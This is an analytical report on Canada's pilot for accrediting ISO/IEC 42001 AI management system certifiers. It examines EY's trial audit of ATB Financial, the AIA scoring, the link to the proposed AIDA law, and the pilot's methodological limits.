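# The Standards Council of Canada's pilot for accrediting ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers

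## Why Canada tested AI certification before the standard was finished, 2020 to 2023

In 2023 the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) ran a trial audit of how ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta, governs its artificial intelligence. SCC is the federal Crown corporation that accredits certifiers and laboratories and represents Canada at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The audit assessed the bank against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing the AI that an organisation builds, buys or uses. Ernst & Young (EY Canada) acted as the certifier. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that writes certification requirements for AI systems, separately assessed one of the bank's AI tools.

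The pilot was meant to teach SCC how to accredit the firms that would later certify organisations against the finished standard, and it accredited no one itself. In September 2025, SCC announced that it had accredited MHM Advisory, the first such firm in Canada (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*).

### The chain from SCC to the bank

Certification is an independent body's finding, after an audit, that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. Accreditation is SCC's formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. Among the pilot's participants, for example, SCC would check EY, EY would audit ATB Financial, and ATB Financial would govern its own AI. A customer who doubts the bank could look to EY's certificate, and then to SCC for assurance about EY. SCC does not inspect the bank's models, but its work includes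 witnessing, in which an SCC assessor watches the certifier carry out an audit.

The Standards Council of Canada uses the term "conformity assessment body" for a firm in EY's position, as well as for laboratories and inspection bodies, according to its *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). Certification bodies are the relevant kind for ISO/IEC 42001.

Unaccredited firms can still sell certificates under this arrangement. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa, a principal at MHM Advisory, warned of cheap offers from such firms because nobody independent has checked them. Costa's firm sells accredited certification, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, but he is right that the independent check is missing. Accreditation also matters abroad, because accreditation bodies join international arrangements under which they recognise one another's work. *Discerning signal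 from noise* (2023), which the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society prepared for SCC, describes membership in these arrangements as a significant factor for companies that use certificates to enter new markets.

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the pattern of older management-system standards, such as those for quality and information security. Its main clauses require an organisation to decide which of its AI the management system covers, make its leaders responsible, plan for risks, provide people and resources, operate the management system, review how well it works and correct what fails. Annex A lists controls, which are specific measures such as assessing an AI system's effects on people or keeping records about data. Annex B gives guidance on putting the controls into practice, including a section on monitoring an AI system once it is in operation.

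An auditor working from this text looks for policies, named roles, records and reviews across all the AI in scope. A certificate would therefore be evidence that a bank has a working routine for finding and handling biased models, but not that any particular model is unbiased. Sartoretto defends this approach on the grounds that such a structure supports consistent results over time, which makes sense for a technology whose individual products change quickly. SCC did not think that assessing the organisation was enough by itself. It compared AI with medical devices, where assurance depends on both the manufacturer's management system and the device, so it added the Responsible AI Institute's assessment of a single system to the pilot.

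When SCC began the pilot, a general standard for certifiers such as EY already existed. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems of any kind. It requires a certifier to use competent auditors and to stay impartial, so a firm may not certify a system it has recently helped to design. It also requires a two-stage first audit, annual surveillance audits, and recertification after three years. Because it covers every kind of management system, it cannot specify what an AI auditor needs to know, or what counts as good evidence that a bank has found all its models. SCC supplements it with its own Requirements and Guidance, which existed only as a prototype during the pilot. ISO and IEC later wrote an AI-specific supplement, ISO/IEC 42006.

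ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. SCC's report on the pilot gives the year as 2024, which is slightly late.

### From a 2020 proposal to the 2022 launch

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) writes that in 2020 Canadian experts on Subcommittee 42, the AI committee that ISO and IEC run jointly, proposed the standard for AI management systems that became ISO/IEC 42001. SCC represents Canada at both organisations and has an interest in taking credit, so the claim needs some caution until the committee's records confirm it. SCC itself says that hundreds of experts then worked on the text for four years.

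Work on accreditation began with a prototype programme, which SCC and the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), developed from 28 October 2020 to 31 March 2021. They used $80,000 (Canadian, like all the sums here) from a fund of the Centre for Regulatory Innovation, a unit of the Treasury Board Secretariat that helps federal regulators try new methods. According to the Centre's *Using Conformity Assessment to Test AI*, SCC brought in federal regulators, conformity assessment bodies and small and medium-sized Canadian AI developers. Together they developed a process for regulators to give their views on what an assessment of an AI management system should require. The project was part of a three-phase plan, with experiments to follow.

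The Centre for Regulatory Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* reports that more than 15 conformity assessment bodies and several regulators took part in the project. It concludes that participants needed clear technical terms, the assessment criteria had to be tested in practice, and regulators had to stay involved. The Centre also credits the project with strengthening the quality and reliability of AI systems in Canada. That claim is hard to accept, because the project lasted five months and produced a prototype for accrediting certifiers, and the Centre offers no measurement of any AI system before or after it.

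The 2021 federal budget gave SCC a larger sum, $8.6 million, for AI standards and conformity assessment. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society lists the pilot among the first initiatives under that funding. The money also supported SCC's wider work on AI standards. Transport Canada's *International Standards* (2023), a progress update covering several departments, describes the Centre's contribution as seed funding and the budget money as full funding.

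The Responsible AI Institute announced the pilot on 26 May 2022 in *RAI Institute and Standards Council of Canada Launch First AI Certification Pilot* (2022), which presented it as a way to work out what an accreditation programme for AI management systems would need. The announcement said SCC would share the results with certifiers and with its counterparts abroad, including those in the United States and Britain. SCC issued its own launch release on 10 June 2022, according to a footnote in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's paper.

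In that release, which survives in the Responsible AI Institute's *SCC Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Management Systems*, SCC named EY Canada as the first certification body to take part. In the first stage, one certifier and one organisation that develops or uses AI would work with the draft standard and the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), the federal government's scored questionnaire on the risks of automated decision systems. SCC did not yet name the bank, and it said more certifiers and AI users would join from 2024. It also said EY would use the draft to "certify" a management system, but EY's actual task was limited to a trial assessment and an analysis of the gaps between the bank's practice and the draft.

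In *Piloting conformity assessment for responsible AI*, a post for Britain's AI Standards Hub, SCC project manager MacCoon later named ATB Financial as the first organisation to undergo the trial. By then EY had sent back a good deal of feedback on using the draft in practice, and SCC had opened a committee for outside observers, many of whom were interested in joining the programme later as certifiers or certified organisations.

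The dates of the pilot work are less clear than those of the press releases. The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* dates the pilot to 2023. In November of that year, Transport Canada still described it as being in an "on-going pre-experiment phase" and invited interested parties to observe. Perhaps the government update was out of date, or perhaps Transport Canada reserved the word "experiment" for a larger, later trial.

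The use of a draft was also less deliberate than the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) suggested in its publicity. *Amplifying Our Impact* (2024), SCC's annual report for 2022–23, presented development alongside an unfinished standard as the pilot's distinctive feature. SCC conceded in its later report on the pilot that the participants had not properly understood at the outset that they would be working from a draft. When the standard's publication was delayed, SCC decided that they should continue with the draft. SCC had planned from early on to build the accreditation programme in parallel with the standard, but the delay partly explains why the bank was never assessed against the final text.

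### What SCC hoped to gain from starting early

Speed was the reason SCC gave most plainly. According to its annual report, conformity assessment typically takes a few years to develop after a standard appears, and SCC wanted it ready as soon as ISO and IEC published. During those years, organisations can adopt the standard and firms can sell certificates against it, but buyers have no accredited certifier to turn to. SCC also saw the pilot as a method it could reuse for other fast-moving technologies. The first Canadian accreditation was announced about 21 months after the standard was published, which missed the aim of immediate availability but may still compare well with the usual few years.

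From the beginning, one motive for the pilot was to gain influence abroad. In 2020–21 the Centre for Regulatory Innovation warned that a delay in building an assessment programme could undermine Canada's attempt to become a leader in international standards for AI and big data. A trial gave Canada something to contribute, because participants could report their difficulties with the draft to the mirror committee, the national group through which Canadian experts comment on international texts. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's paper, the United States, China and the European Union can shape AI standards through the size of their markets, while a smaller country has to watch what those markets will demand of its exporters. Such a country gains more from a certificate that is accepted abroad than from a rule that applies only at home.

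The third motive was regulation. Expert committees continually revise standards, so the Centre argued that regulators who want flexible rules can rely on accredited certification to the current standard instead of rewriting technical requirements in law whenever the technology changes. Transport Canada also reported concerns among business stakeholders that the lack of common standards and certification for AI was holding back innovation and competitiveness.

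These motives led SCC to ask two questions. It wanted to know whether its Requirements and Guidance document was clear and appropriate when a certifier used it with ISO/IEC 17021-1. It also wanted information on whether an AI management system could affect the level of risk of AI products, so that regulators could judge whether to use such systems. Both questions appear in the project description in the Centre for Regulatory Innovation's *Regulatory Experimentation Expense Fund*, which offers regulators up to $1.4 million a year for experiments.

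The two questions require very different evidence. One careful audit can expose an unclear requirement, because the auditor will not know what to ask for. Finding out whether a management system lowers a product's risk requires measuring the risk with and without the system, then ruling out other causes of any change. SCC planned to have the bank complete the AIA before and after the assessment. The second question matters much more to a regulator, because a bank can have excellent paperwork and a harmful model, and a certificate that made no difference to the model would do little to help enforce a law about harm.

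### The law that certification was meant to support

The law SCC had in mind was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government introduced it on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, which also proposed a new privacy law for business. That was six days after SCC's launch release and about twenty months after the prototype project started, so the bill cannot have been the original reason for the work. ISED backed the pilot and was also the department responsible for the bill.

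AIDA placed its main duties on businesses responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains, whoever was responsible for a system would first have to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, they would need measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output. Harm meant physical or psychological harm to a person, damage to their property, or economic loss. Biased output meant content, decisions, recommendations or predictions that unjustifiably disadvantaged someone on a ground of discrimination that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. Businesses would also have to monitor whether their measures worked, keep records, publish a description of the system, and notify the minister if it caused or was likely to cause material harm.

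The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, which ISED released in March 2023, set out how the proposed act would work. Duties would depend on what a business did with a system. A firm that trained a high-impact system and put it on the market would be responsible for testing it and documenting its limits. Another firm using that system would have to check that its own use was appropriate, monitor the results and publish a description of the system. The minister could order a business to produce records, order an independent audit or, where harm was imminent, order the business to stop using the system. Three new criminal offences would cover the worst conduct, such as making a system available while knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, if that harm then occurred.

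The bill as introduced left much of its substance to later regulations, including which systems were high-impact, what specific measures businesses had to take, and how administrative fines would work. The government's list of systems of interest included screening for credit and employment, which made the subject relevant to any bank, but the list had no legal force. The government expected consultation and drafting to take two years after the bill passed, so no duty would apply before 2025. In late 2023 it proposed to list the classes of high-impact use in a schedule to the Act itself. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) shows this change marked up against the original text.

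The bill's preamble stated that AI development across borders "should be consistent with national and international standards". In the companion document, the government committed to drawing on international standards when it wrote the required measures, and said that voluntary certifications "can play an important role" while the field was developing. If the bill passed, the government would then consult on which standards and certifications to consider. Neither the bill nor the companion document required businesses to obtain a certificate or promised that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would count as compliance.

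The European Union's draft AI Act went further: it would let companies show that they met the law's requirements by following standards that European standards bodies wrote for the purpose. In January 2023, the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society compared the two approaches and concluded that it "remains unclear whether and how Canada" would rely on standards and conformity assessment in the same way.

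In its report on the pilot, the Standards Council of Canada argued that a management-system standard sets basic requirements for organisations, and that these requirements can support regulatory aims such as those of AIDA. It also noted that Canadian governments often rely on accreditation when they recognise certifiers under other regulatory regimes. The pilot aimed partly to find out whether certification could support federal AI policy in this way.

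The government expected businesses to have internal governance processes and to document their policies, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would examine much the same material. But AIDA's central duties concerned the risks of a particular high-impact system, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns the organisation that runs it. A certified bank, for example, would still have had to show that its credit model did not discriminate. Certification would have carried legal weight only if the government had written it into the regulations.

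openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) records that Bill C-27 had been before a committee of the House of Commons since 24 April 2023. SCC was still calling AIDA "forthcoming" in September 2024. The prorogation of Parliament in January 2025 ended the session, and the bill lapsed before the House could vote on a final version. By then ISO/IEC 42001 had been out for a year, and Canadian organisations that wanted a certificate had to have commercial reasons for getting one.

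## How the pilot assessed ATB Financial and what it measured

ATB Financial completed the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before and after EY's trial audit, and SCC used the two sets of scores as evidence of whether an AI management system affects risk. ATB's score for managing risk rose, but SCC has not published by how much, and the pilot's design could not show why. The Responsible AI Institute separately assessed one of the bank's AI systems, which received a provisional certification.

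### Who did what

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) designed and managed the pilot and advised the participants. EY was the trial certification body. According to SCC, EY's lead assessor had already given feedback on ISO's greenhouse gas standards and on the work of several other standards bodies, including the Responsible AI Institute.

Both halves of the pilot assessed ATB Financial. It had $58.3 billion in assets, nearly 800,000 clients and long experience of meeting requirements from provincial and federal financial supervisors. It also had an established model risk management group, which reviews the bank's models independently. The Responsible AI Institute called ATB "an ideal candidate" because the bank's responsible AI work was already mature.

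The Institute was both scheme owner and assessor. A scheme owner writes and maintains certification requirements for a defined kind of product or system, and someone else normally does the assessing. Fairly AI, which runs AI safety and compliance platforms, helped the Institute test controls that required extra expertise.

Several of these participants had ties before the pilot. ATB was a member of the Responsible AI Institute and had built its responsible AI practice with the Institute's support. The Institute noted at the launch that Ashley Casovan, who led it when the pilot began, had earlier led the development of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. That directive makes the AIA mandatory for federal departments. These ties probably helped SCC start an unusual project, but they make the pilot a weaker guide to how a certifier would fare with a client with no such background.

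### EY's assessment against the draft standard

ATB began by completing the AIA, which gave the pilot a baseline. The tool was built for government, but it is open source, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page invites people outside government to use it.

EY then turned the draft standard into a questionnaire, drawing on the controls in Annex A, the guidance in Annex B and leading industry practice. For each requirement, it worked out what ATB should be doing and what documents would prove it. The draft did not always make this clear, so EY added its own detail, for example on the system ATB would need to inventory its AI. EY then compared the bank's existing practices with the resulting list to see where they matched the draft and where they differed.

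Participants could read the draft only after joining the Canadian mirror committee, which slowed the work. They also worried that the criteria they were working to meet might later change. SCC dealt with this by showing them updates to the draft and passing their comments to the committee.

SCC writes that EY's mapping also enabled ATB to strengthen its AI governance and risk management, and that EY identified sector-specific controls that "would help guide ATB towards compliance". ATB then completed the assessment against the draft and filled in the AIA again so the two sets of scores could be compared. SCC describes the later scores as coming after "AIMS conformity" (AIMS is its abbreviation for the AI management system standard). It does not list which requirements ATB met, so it is hard to tell how much the bank's management system changed between the two AIAs.

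### The Responsible AI Institute's assessment of one system

For the other assessment, ATB chose a recommender system it had developed itself, which prompts employees who serve retail customers about the "Next Best Conversation" to have with them. According to SCC, ATB chose the system because it directly affects customers and is exposed to ethical and reputational risks. In the assessment, however, it counted as a "low-risk, low agency AI system", so some requirements did not apply and the required scores were adjusted. Both descriptions can be right, since a bad prompt could lead an employee to pitch an unsuitable product, but the employee can also ignore it.

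The plan had sounded more demanding in the spring of 2023. Cybersecurity Law Report's *First independent certification of responsible AI launches* (2023) described EY using the Institute's scheme to assess ATB's automated lending. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, then the Institute's director of partnerships, answered questions about the "automated lending certification pilot" without correcting the description. SCC and the Institute do not mention lending in their accounts of the finished pilot, and they name the Institute, not EY, as the assessor. Lending would have been a harder test, because a biased credit model can lead a lender to wrongly refuse someone a loan. EY would also have been a more independent judge of the scheme than the Institute, which wrote it.

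The scheme draws on principles and standards from bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and ISO. At the time of the interview it had between 89 and 100 questions, depending on the use of AI, and assessors scored the maturity of each answer from 0 to 5. They then combined the answers into scores for six areas:

- explainability and interpretability
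- data and system operations
- accountability
- consumer protection
- bias and fairness
- robustness

The resulting certificate covers one use of AI, not the company behind it. Lefaivre Škopac compared this to certifying a green building without certifying the real estate company.

The Institute first calibrated the scheme to ATB's system by studying the setting in which the bank used the system, identifying possible impacts, checking its conclusions with subject experts and choosing the controls that applied. For the evidence review, ATB answered the calibrated questions and supplied documents. The Institute asked for more where something was missing or unclear, and Fairly AI helped with the more technical controls. After a final submission date, the Institute scored the material. It was not allowed to coach ATB or Fairly AI, a stricter rule than EY worked under.

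As a result of the trial, the Institute removed or changed about 5 of roughly 100 questions, so it judged most of the scheme usable on a real system. The trial did not examine whether systems that score well also treat customers better.

The Institute gave ATB's system a provisional certification. Sartoretto describes this half of the pilot as aligned to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products and services, but the certificate did not come from an accredited body. The Institute's 2022 plan had assigned the audit to an accredited third party, but the pilot had no formal auditor. The Institute was also funded by its members, including ATB, which gave it an obvious interest in the result. SCC was less critical, concluding that trained assessors could improve the process next time.

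### How the AIA turns answers into a level

The AIA's two main scores are raw impact, which measures the risks of automating a decision, and mitigation, which measures how well the organisation manages those risks. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, the current version has 65 questions that contribute up to 169 points of raw impact. Data and impact on people account for most of those points. Another 41 questions contribute up to 77 points of mitigation, for consultation and for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

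The system's level depends on a third number, the current score, taken as a percentage of the maximum. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score. At 80% or more, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) anything above that.

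In a hypothetical example that does not use ATB's numbers, a system has a raw impact score of 94 out of 169. The threshold for the deduction is 80% of 77, or 61.6 points, so the system needs at least 62 points of mitigation.

| Mitigation score (out of 77) | Share of maximum | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52% | 94 | 56% | III |
| 55 | 71% | 94 | 56% | III |
| 62 | 81% | 79.9 | 47% | II |

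The improvement from 40 to 55 points does not change the system's impact level, but the next 7 points lower it from high to moderate. For a riskier system, even full marks may not lower the level. With a raw score of 118, the deduction leaves about 100 points, or 59%, which is still Level III.

Real assessments can also fall short of the threshold. One set of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a system used in handling claims, gives a mitigation score of 29 and a raw score of 30. The current score stayed at 30, and the raw score alone put the system at Level I.

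The maximums have changed. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46. The 80% and 15% rules were the same, so 37 mitigation points were enough for the deduction. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2025) also describes an update in 2023, the year of the pilot, which added questions about effects on particular populations. SCC does not state which version ATB used, or whether the bank used the same one both times.

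### What the rise in ATB's score measured

SCC reports the result in one sentence of its conclusions, which says that ATB's AIA risk mitigation score went up. It gives no figures for either assessment and does not say whether the raw impact score changed or whether the system moved to a different level. From this, readers cannot tell whether the score rose by a single point or by enough to earn the deduction. The details are in a final report to the Centre for Regulatory Innovation's experiment fund, which SCC offers on request.

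The federal government generally asks for more openness than this. The Centre for Regulatory Innovation's *Regulators' Experimentation Toolkit* cites a 2016 direction to senior officials that calls for "transparent publication of positive, negative and neutral results". Departments must also publish their final AIAs. ATB is not a department and may have good commercial reasons to keep its answers private, but publishing only the scores would have revealed very little.

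It is also unclear whether the scores apply to individual systems or to a whole organization. The AIA is designed to assess one automated system at a time, but SCC writes of monitoring "an organization's risk score" and does not name the system or systems that ATB entered. Some of the questions must have suited a bank poorly, since the AIA classifies decisions by types of government business, such as social assistance and licensing.

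More fundamentally, the AIA's mitigation questions overlap with ISO/IEC 42001. They cover consultations, processes for checking data, audit trails, ways to challenge a decision and privacy safeguards, and an auditor applying the standard looks for much of the same material. A bank that prepares for the audit will therefore tend to score better on the AIA, even if its models treat customers exactly as before.

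The score can rise even when the bank has added no safeguard. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells users who do not know an answer to pick the lowest-scoring option. If a bank's staff are unsure whether a system has an adequate audit trail, they get the lowest score for that question. If the audit shows them that the trail already existed, they can claim the points next time. Something like this may have happened at ATB, because SCC reports that the pilot identified existing processes, such as "anytime feedback", that could also capture concerns about AI. A bank benefits from knowing what safeguards it has, but that knowledge does not necessarily reduce harm.

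The AIA's accuracy is also uncertain. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early criticism that a questionnaire may be a weak evaluation tool and that the impact score is open to interpretation. Kaye concluded in 2025 that a more robust assessment is needed to find out whether the scoring works as intended.

### Why the pilot could not establish a cause

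SCC used a pre-post design, which measures the same group before and after a change. The Centre for Regulatory Innovation's toolkit rates this design's causal power as low because there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the change. For example, if an outcome was already improving, a pre-post test can wrongly credit the improvement to the intervention (Hopkins, Breckon and Lawrence, 2020, *The Experimenter's Inventory*).

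That worry is realistic here. SCC writes that ATB's governance process "is constantly improving". Interest in AI governance also grew quickly in 2023, when Lefaivre Škopac said that boards were asking executives how their organisations were managing AI. ATB also wrote more specific materials to meet the requirements of the Responsible AI Institute's assessment, which could have raised its score if it wrote them before completing the AIA again.

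EY's help makes the result even harder to interpret. SCC notes that in a "normal" setting, a certifier would only assess conformity and would not help achieve it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 has impartiality rules to keep these roles separate. The pilot therefore tested the draft standard together with EY's expert advice, and the standard might have less effect without it. Organisations can get similar help by hiring a separate consultant before an audit, but any improvement would then be partly due to the consultant.

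ATB also filled in the questionnaire itself both times, and it knew SCC would compare the results. SCC describes no independent check of the answers. For federal systems, peer review requirements become stricter as the impact level rises.

The choice of ATB could have biased the result in either direction. A bank with mature governance has less room to improve, so a less prepared organisation might have gained more. But according to the Centre's toolkit, organisations that opt in to an experiment may be more flexible or better able to change. ATB had staff who could understand the requirements and act on them, and a small company might have managed much less in the same time. Results from one bank cannot show which effect was larger.

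SCC's main finding was that the pilot showed "a potential link" between certification and a better ability to identify and mitigate AI risks. Even this cautious wording may slightly overstate the evidence, since nobody certified ATB's management system. The most concrete change SCC reports is that the bank made AI impact assessment a required practice after seeing the results, which shows that ATB found the exercise useful.

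SCC also proposed the method as a possible model for testing other standards. An organisation would try out a new or draft standard, and SCC would check whether an existing measure of quality or performance changed. This is a reasonable first step because it is fairly quick and cheap and can expose problems while a text is still a draft. In its toolkit, the Centre also recommends pre-post experiments for testing feasibility and shaping ideas that can be tested more rigorously later.

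To learn whether a standard reduces risk, SCC would need a benchmark, such as the rate of errors or complaints, that does not just repeat the standard's own requirements. It would also need similar organisations that completed the same measurements without adopting the standard. The toolkit rates the causal power of such a comparison as medium, even when the organisations are not assigned at random.

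## What the pilot showed about auditing an organisation's AI

The pilot showed where an auditor is likely to have difficulty, though it could not show whether certification makes a bank's AI safer. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) listed the difficulties in its September 2024 report. Some came from the draft's wording, and others would arise in any audit of a large organisation's AI.

### Knowing whether the list of AI is complete

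SCC says "the most significant challenge" for both EY and ATB Financial was working out whether the bank knew about all of its AI. A bank's model risk group usually knows about the models that the bank's own data scientists build, but it may not know about a marketing team's machine-learning project, an open-source tool, a vendor's model, or a prediction feature inside finance and purchasing software.

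Gaps in the list matter because auditors work from samples. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires sampling, according to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body that reproduces the standard's clauses. Suppose a bank has 50 AI systems but lists only 40, and the auditor picks 8 from the list to see whether the bank has assessed their effects on people. The 10 unlisted systems have no chance of being examined. If the bank has assessed all 40 listed systems and none of the others, the auditor will find a perfect record even after examining all 40, although the true rate is 80%. The missing systems are also likely to be the worst governed, because a team that never registered its tool has probably not assessed it either.

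Auditors must tell the client that sampling leaves some uncertainty. A larger sample is less likely to be unrepresentative, but it still cannot include a system that is missing from the list it is drawn from.

To test whether an organisation's list of AI systems is complete, the auditor has to look for AI in other sources, such as purchase records, software licences or interviews, and check whether it is on the list. If an organisation had 50 systems, 10 of them unlisted, and one of these sources covered them all, a random sample of 5 would have a 69% chance of including at least one unlisted system, and a sample of 10 would have a 92% chance. Real sources are less complete. For example, purchase records can miss an AI feature that arrived in a routine software update.

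As a remedy, SCC suggests only that it and certifiers share guidance on what they expect, noting that organisations can meet a requirement in different ways. It does not describe a method for testing completeness. ISO/IEC 42006 now requires the certifier to ensure that the client's scope includes all significant processes and risks, according to NABCB, but the auditor still has to work out where to look for them.

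### Disputed terms

EY and ATB also disagreed or were unsure about what some words meant, including "organization" and "bias". The meaning of "organization" can determine whether a list is complete. The published standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), applies the word only to the part of a larger entity that falls within the management system's scope. If the 10 unlisted systems all belong to the bank's wealth management business, the list would be incomplete for a certificate covering the whole bank but complete for one covering only retail banking. A customer would need to read the certificate's scope to know which applies.

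"Bias" can mean a systematic error in a model's estimates or unfair treatment of a group of people. A bank's credit model could predict defaults equally well for two groups and still lead the bank to refuse one of them far more often. The auditor needs to know which problem the bank is supposed to look for before deciding whether its tests are adequate.

SCC passed these comments to the international committee through the Canadian mirror committee, but reports that they "could not be incorporated" into ISO/IEC 42001. They probably came too late. SCC instead pointed to supporting standards, training and continued international work to align interpretations. One of those standards, ISO/IEC 22989, defines AI terms and was published in 2022, so it was probably available while EY and ATB were still confused about terminology. The Centre for Regulatory Innovation had already listed terminology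 as a lesson of the 2020–21 prototype. ISO/IEC 42006 now requires every auditor to know the concepts in ISO/IEC 22989, which should help certifiers.

Translation can add to the confusion. The French version of the Standards Council of Canada's report, *Rapport sur les leçons tirées du projet pilote d’accréditation en matière d’IA* (2024), calls the AI inventory system a "système de gestion des stocks", a phrase that normally refers to goods in a warehouse.

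### Strong on older AI, weak on generative AI

An organisation may be good at managing classical AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, but have much less experience with generative AI, which produces text or images. SCC found it unclear how such an organisation could conform to every part of the standard. The auditor has to recommend a single certification decision, and strong controls on loan-scoring models do little to stop a chatbot from giving customers wrong advice.

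The organisation could leave generative AI out of the certificate's scope if this would not mislead customers. Otherwise, the auditor must judge whether the weakness is serious enough to block certification or whether a plan to correct it is enough. SCC said additional guidance would explain how to treat uneven maturity at the first audit and later.

Later audits matter because an organisation can adopt a new kind of AI within months, while surveillance audits may be a year apart. Existing systems can also get worse as the data they receive changes, even if nobody alters the model. ATB's experience led SCC to suggest recurring controls for tools used across an enterprise, citing the draft's guidance on operating and monitoring AI systems.

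### What counts as enough evidence

SCC concludes that other certifiers may need to add their own detail to Annex B, as EY did, to make clear which documents would prove a control is in place. But if each certifier writes its own list of evidence, one may accept a written policy where another asks for proof that staff followed it. SCC had wanted to know whether the text was clear enough for repeatable audits, and it was not clear enough about what counts as evidence.

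ATB was also sometimes unsure whether it had to supply all the evidence listed. SCC suggested that the guidance mark items as "required" or "optional".

*Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, settles part of this. An organisation must produce a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies what it has included or left out. It does not have to use every control in Annex A, or justify departing from the guidance in Annex B, which is only a starting point.

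Some of the wording is still awkward. Under one control, an organisation "shall" define what an AI system needs for its ongoing operation, and "at the minimum, this should include" monitoring, repairs, updates and support. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so two careful auditors could disagree about whether a bank with no process for repairs meets the control.

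The standard is deliberately vague in parts because it has to suit organisations of any size. A fixed list of documents that a bank could produce easily might overwhelm a company with five employees. Someone therefore has to decide what is enough in each case, and ATB found even that hard to organise. Many controls involved several teams, which had to understand why the work mattered before they could help. At the project level, the bank's biggest difficulty was matching its resources to the completeness of the work.

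SCC also concludes that certification may give small and medium-sized AI organisations a useful baseline understanding of governance. That is plausible, but the pilot assessed only a large bank, so it provides little evidence either way.

### Suppliers and overlapping assessments

A bank usually has to negotiate with its vendors to get them to adopt the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, and SCC notes that vendors may not favour those controls. ATB already had model risk policies for vendors but still found it hard to ensure that its vendors developed AI responsibly.

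The published standard requires an organisation to have a process for ensuring that its use of suppliers' products fits its own approach to responsible AI. An auditor can check that process and the contracts. But if a vendor refuses to reveal how it trained a model, the bank must decide whether to test the model, accept the remaining risk or buy something else. A small bank dealing with a very large software company may have few good choices. SCC asked for clearer supply-chain requirements and further study of how far third-party risk extends, a question the mirror committee had also noted.

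ATB also had trouble distinguishing the organisation-level requirements from those in the Responsible AI Institute's assessment of its recommender system. For example, the management system standard requires a process for assessing AI's effects on people, while an assessor of one system wants to know what those effects are. The same document may serve both purposes, but a good general procedure does not prove that the bank followed it for the recommender.

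SCC recommended trained assessors for both kinds of assessment and thought some work could be saved where requirements overlap. It also wanted clearer guidance on the "object of conformity", the exact thing a certificate covers. This object is harder to define for AI than for many products, because an update can change the system after the assessor has finished. SCC expected a review of ISO/IEC 17067, which covers product certification schemes, to help.

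### Accounting firms and the limit on advice

Accounting firms such as EY must also follow their local professional code of conduct, which SCC warns may impede an ISO assessment. SCC mentions the requirements for chartered professional accountants in Ontario, but does not say which rules could interfere or whether they caused trouble during the pilot.

Confidentiality is one area where accountants' professional codes may conflict with ISO rules. If a certifier's contract with its accreditation body authorises it to release client information, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to notify the client, unless the law prohibits this. If an accountant's code required the client's consent, notification would not be enough. If such conflicts kept large accounting firms away, buyers would have fewer certifiers to choose from and would lose access to those firms' long experience of auditing banks.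 SCC proposed that professional bodies and standards organisations make their rules compatible, or at least minimise conflicts.

Every accredited certifier must limit the advice it gives, though EY did not have to in the pilot. According to NABCB's checklist, an auditor may explain a finding, clarify a requirement and point out opportunities for improvement, but may not recommend specific solutions. For example, an auditor could tell a bank that its list omits three vendor models, but not which inventory software to buy.

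ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for information security, data protection or risk. A firm that sells such advice would often have to choose between advising an organisation and certifying it.

These rules make unclear requirements a bigger problem. Clients need more help when the standard is less specific, but the certifier who knows the requirements best is allowed to give only limited help. SCC saw an opportunity for guidance on how organisations in different sectors can conform. If that guidance is public and general, certifiers can teach it without advising a particular client.

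### The cost of working from a draft

All of this was harder because the standard was published late, the draft was available only through the mirror committee, and the requirements might still change. SCC also had to put significant resources into managing the project and advising the participants.

In return, the participants had a chance to influence the standard. The comments on terminology did not change ISO/IEC 42001, but SCC says that participants' comments led to discussions about national and international guidance documents. Guidance can help auditors and is easier to revise than a standard, though a clearer standard would have been a bigger improvement.

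The draft also makes some of the lessons harder to use. SCC does not say which version the participants had or which of their complaints the final text resolved, so an auditor reading the report has to compare each complaint with the published standard.

### SCC's 2025 account and the case for sector schemes

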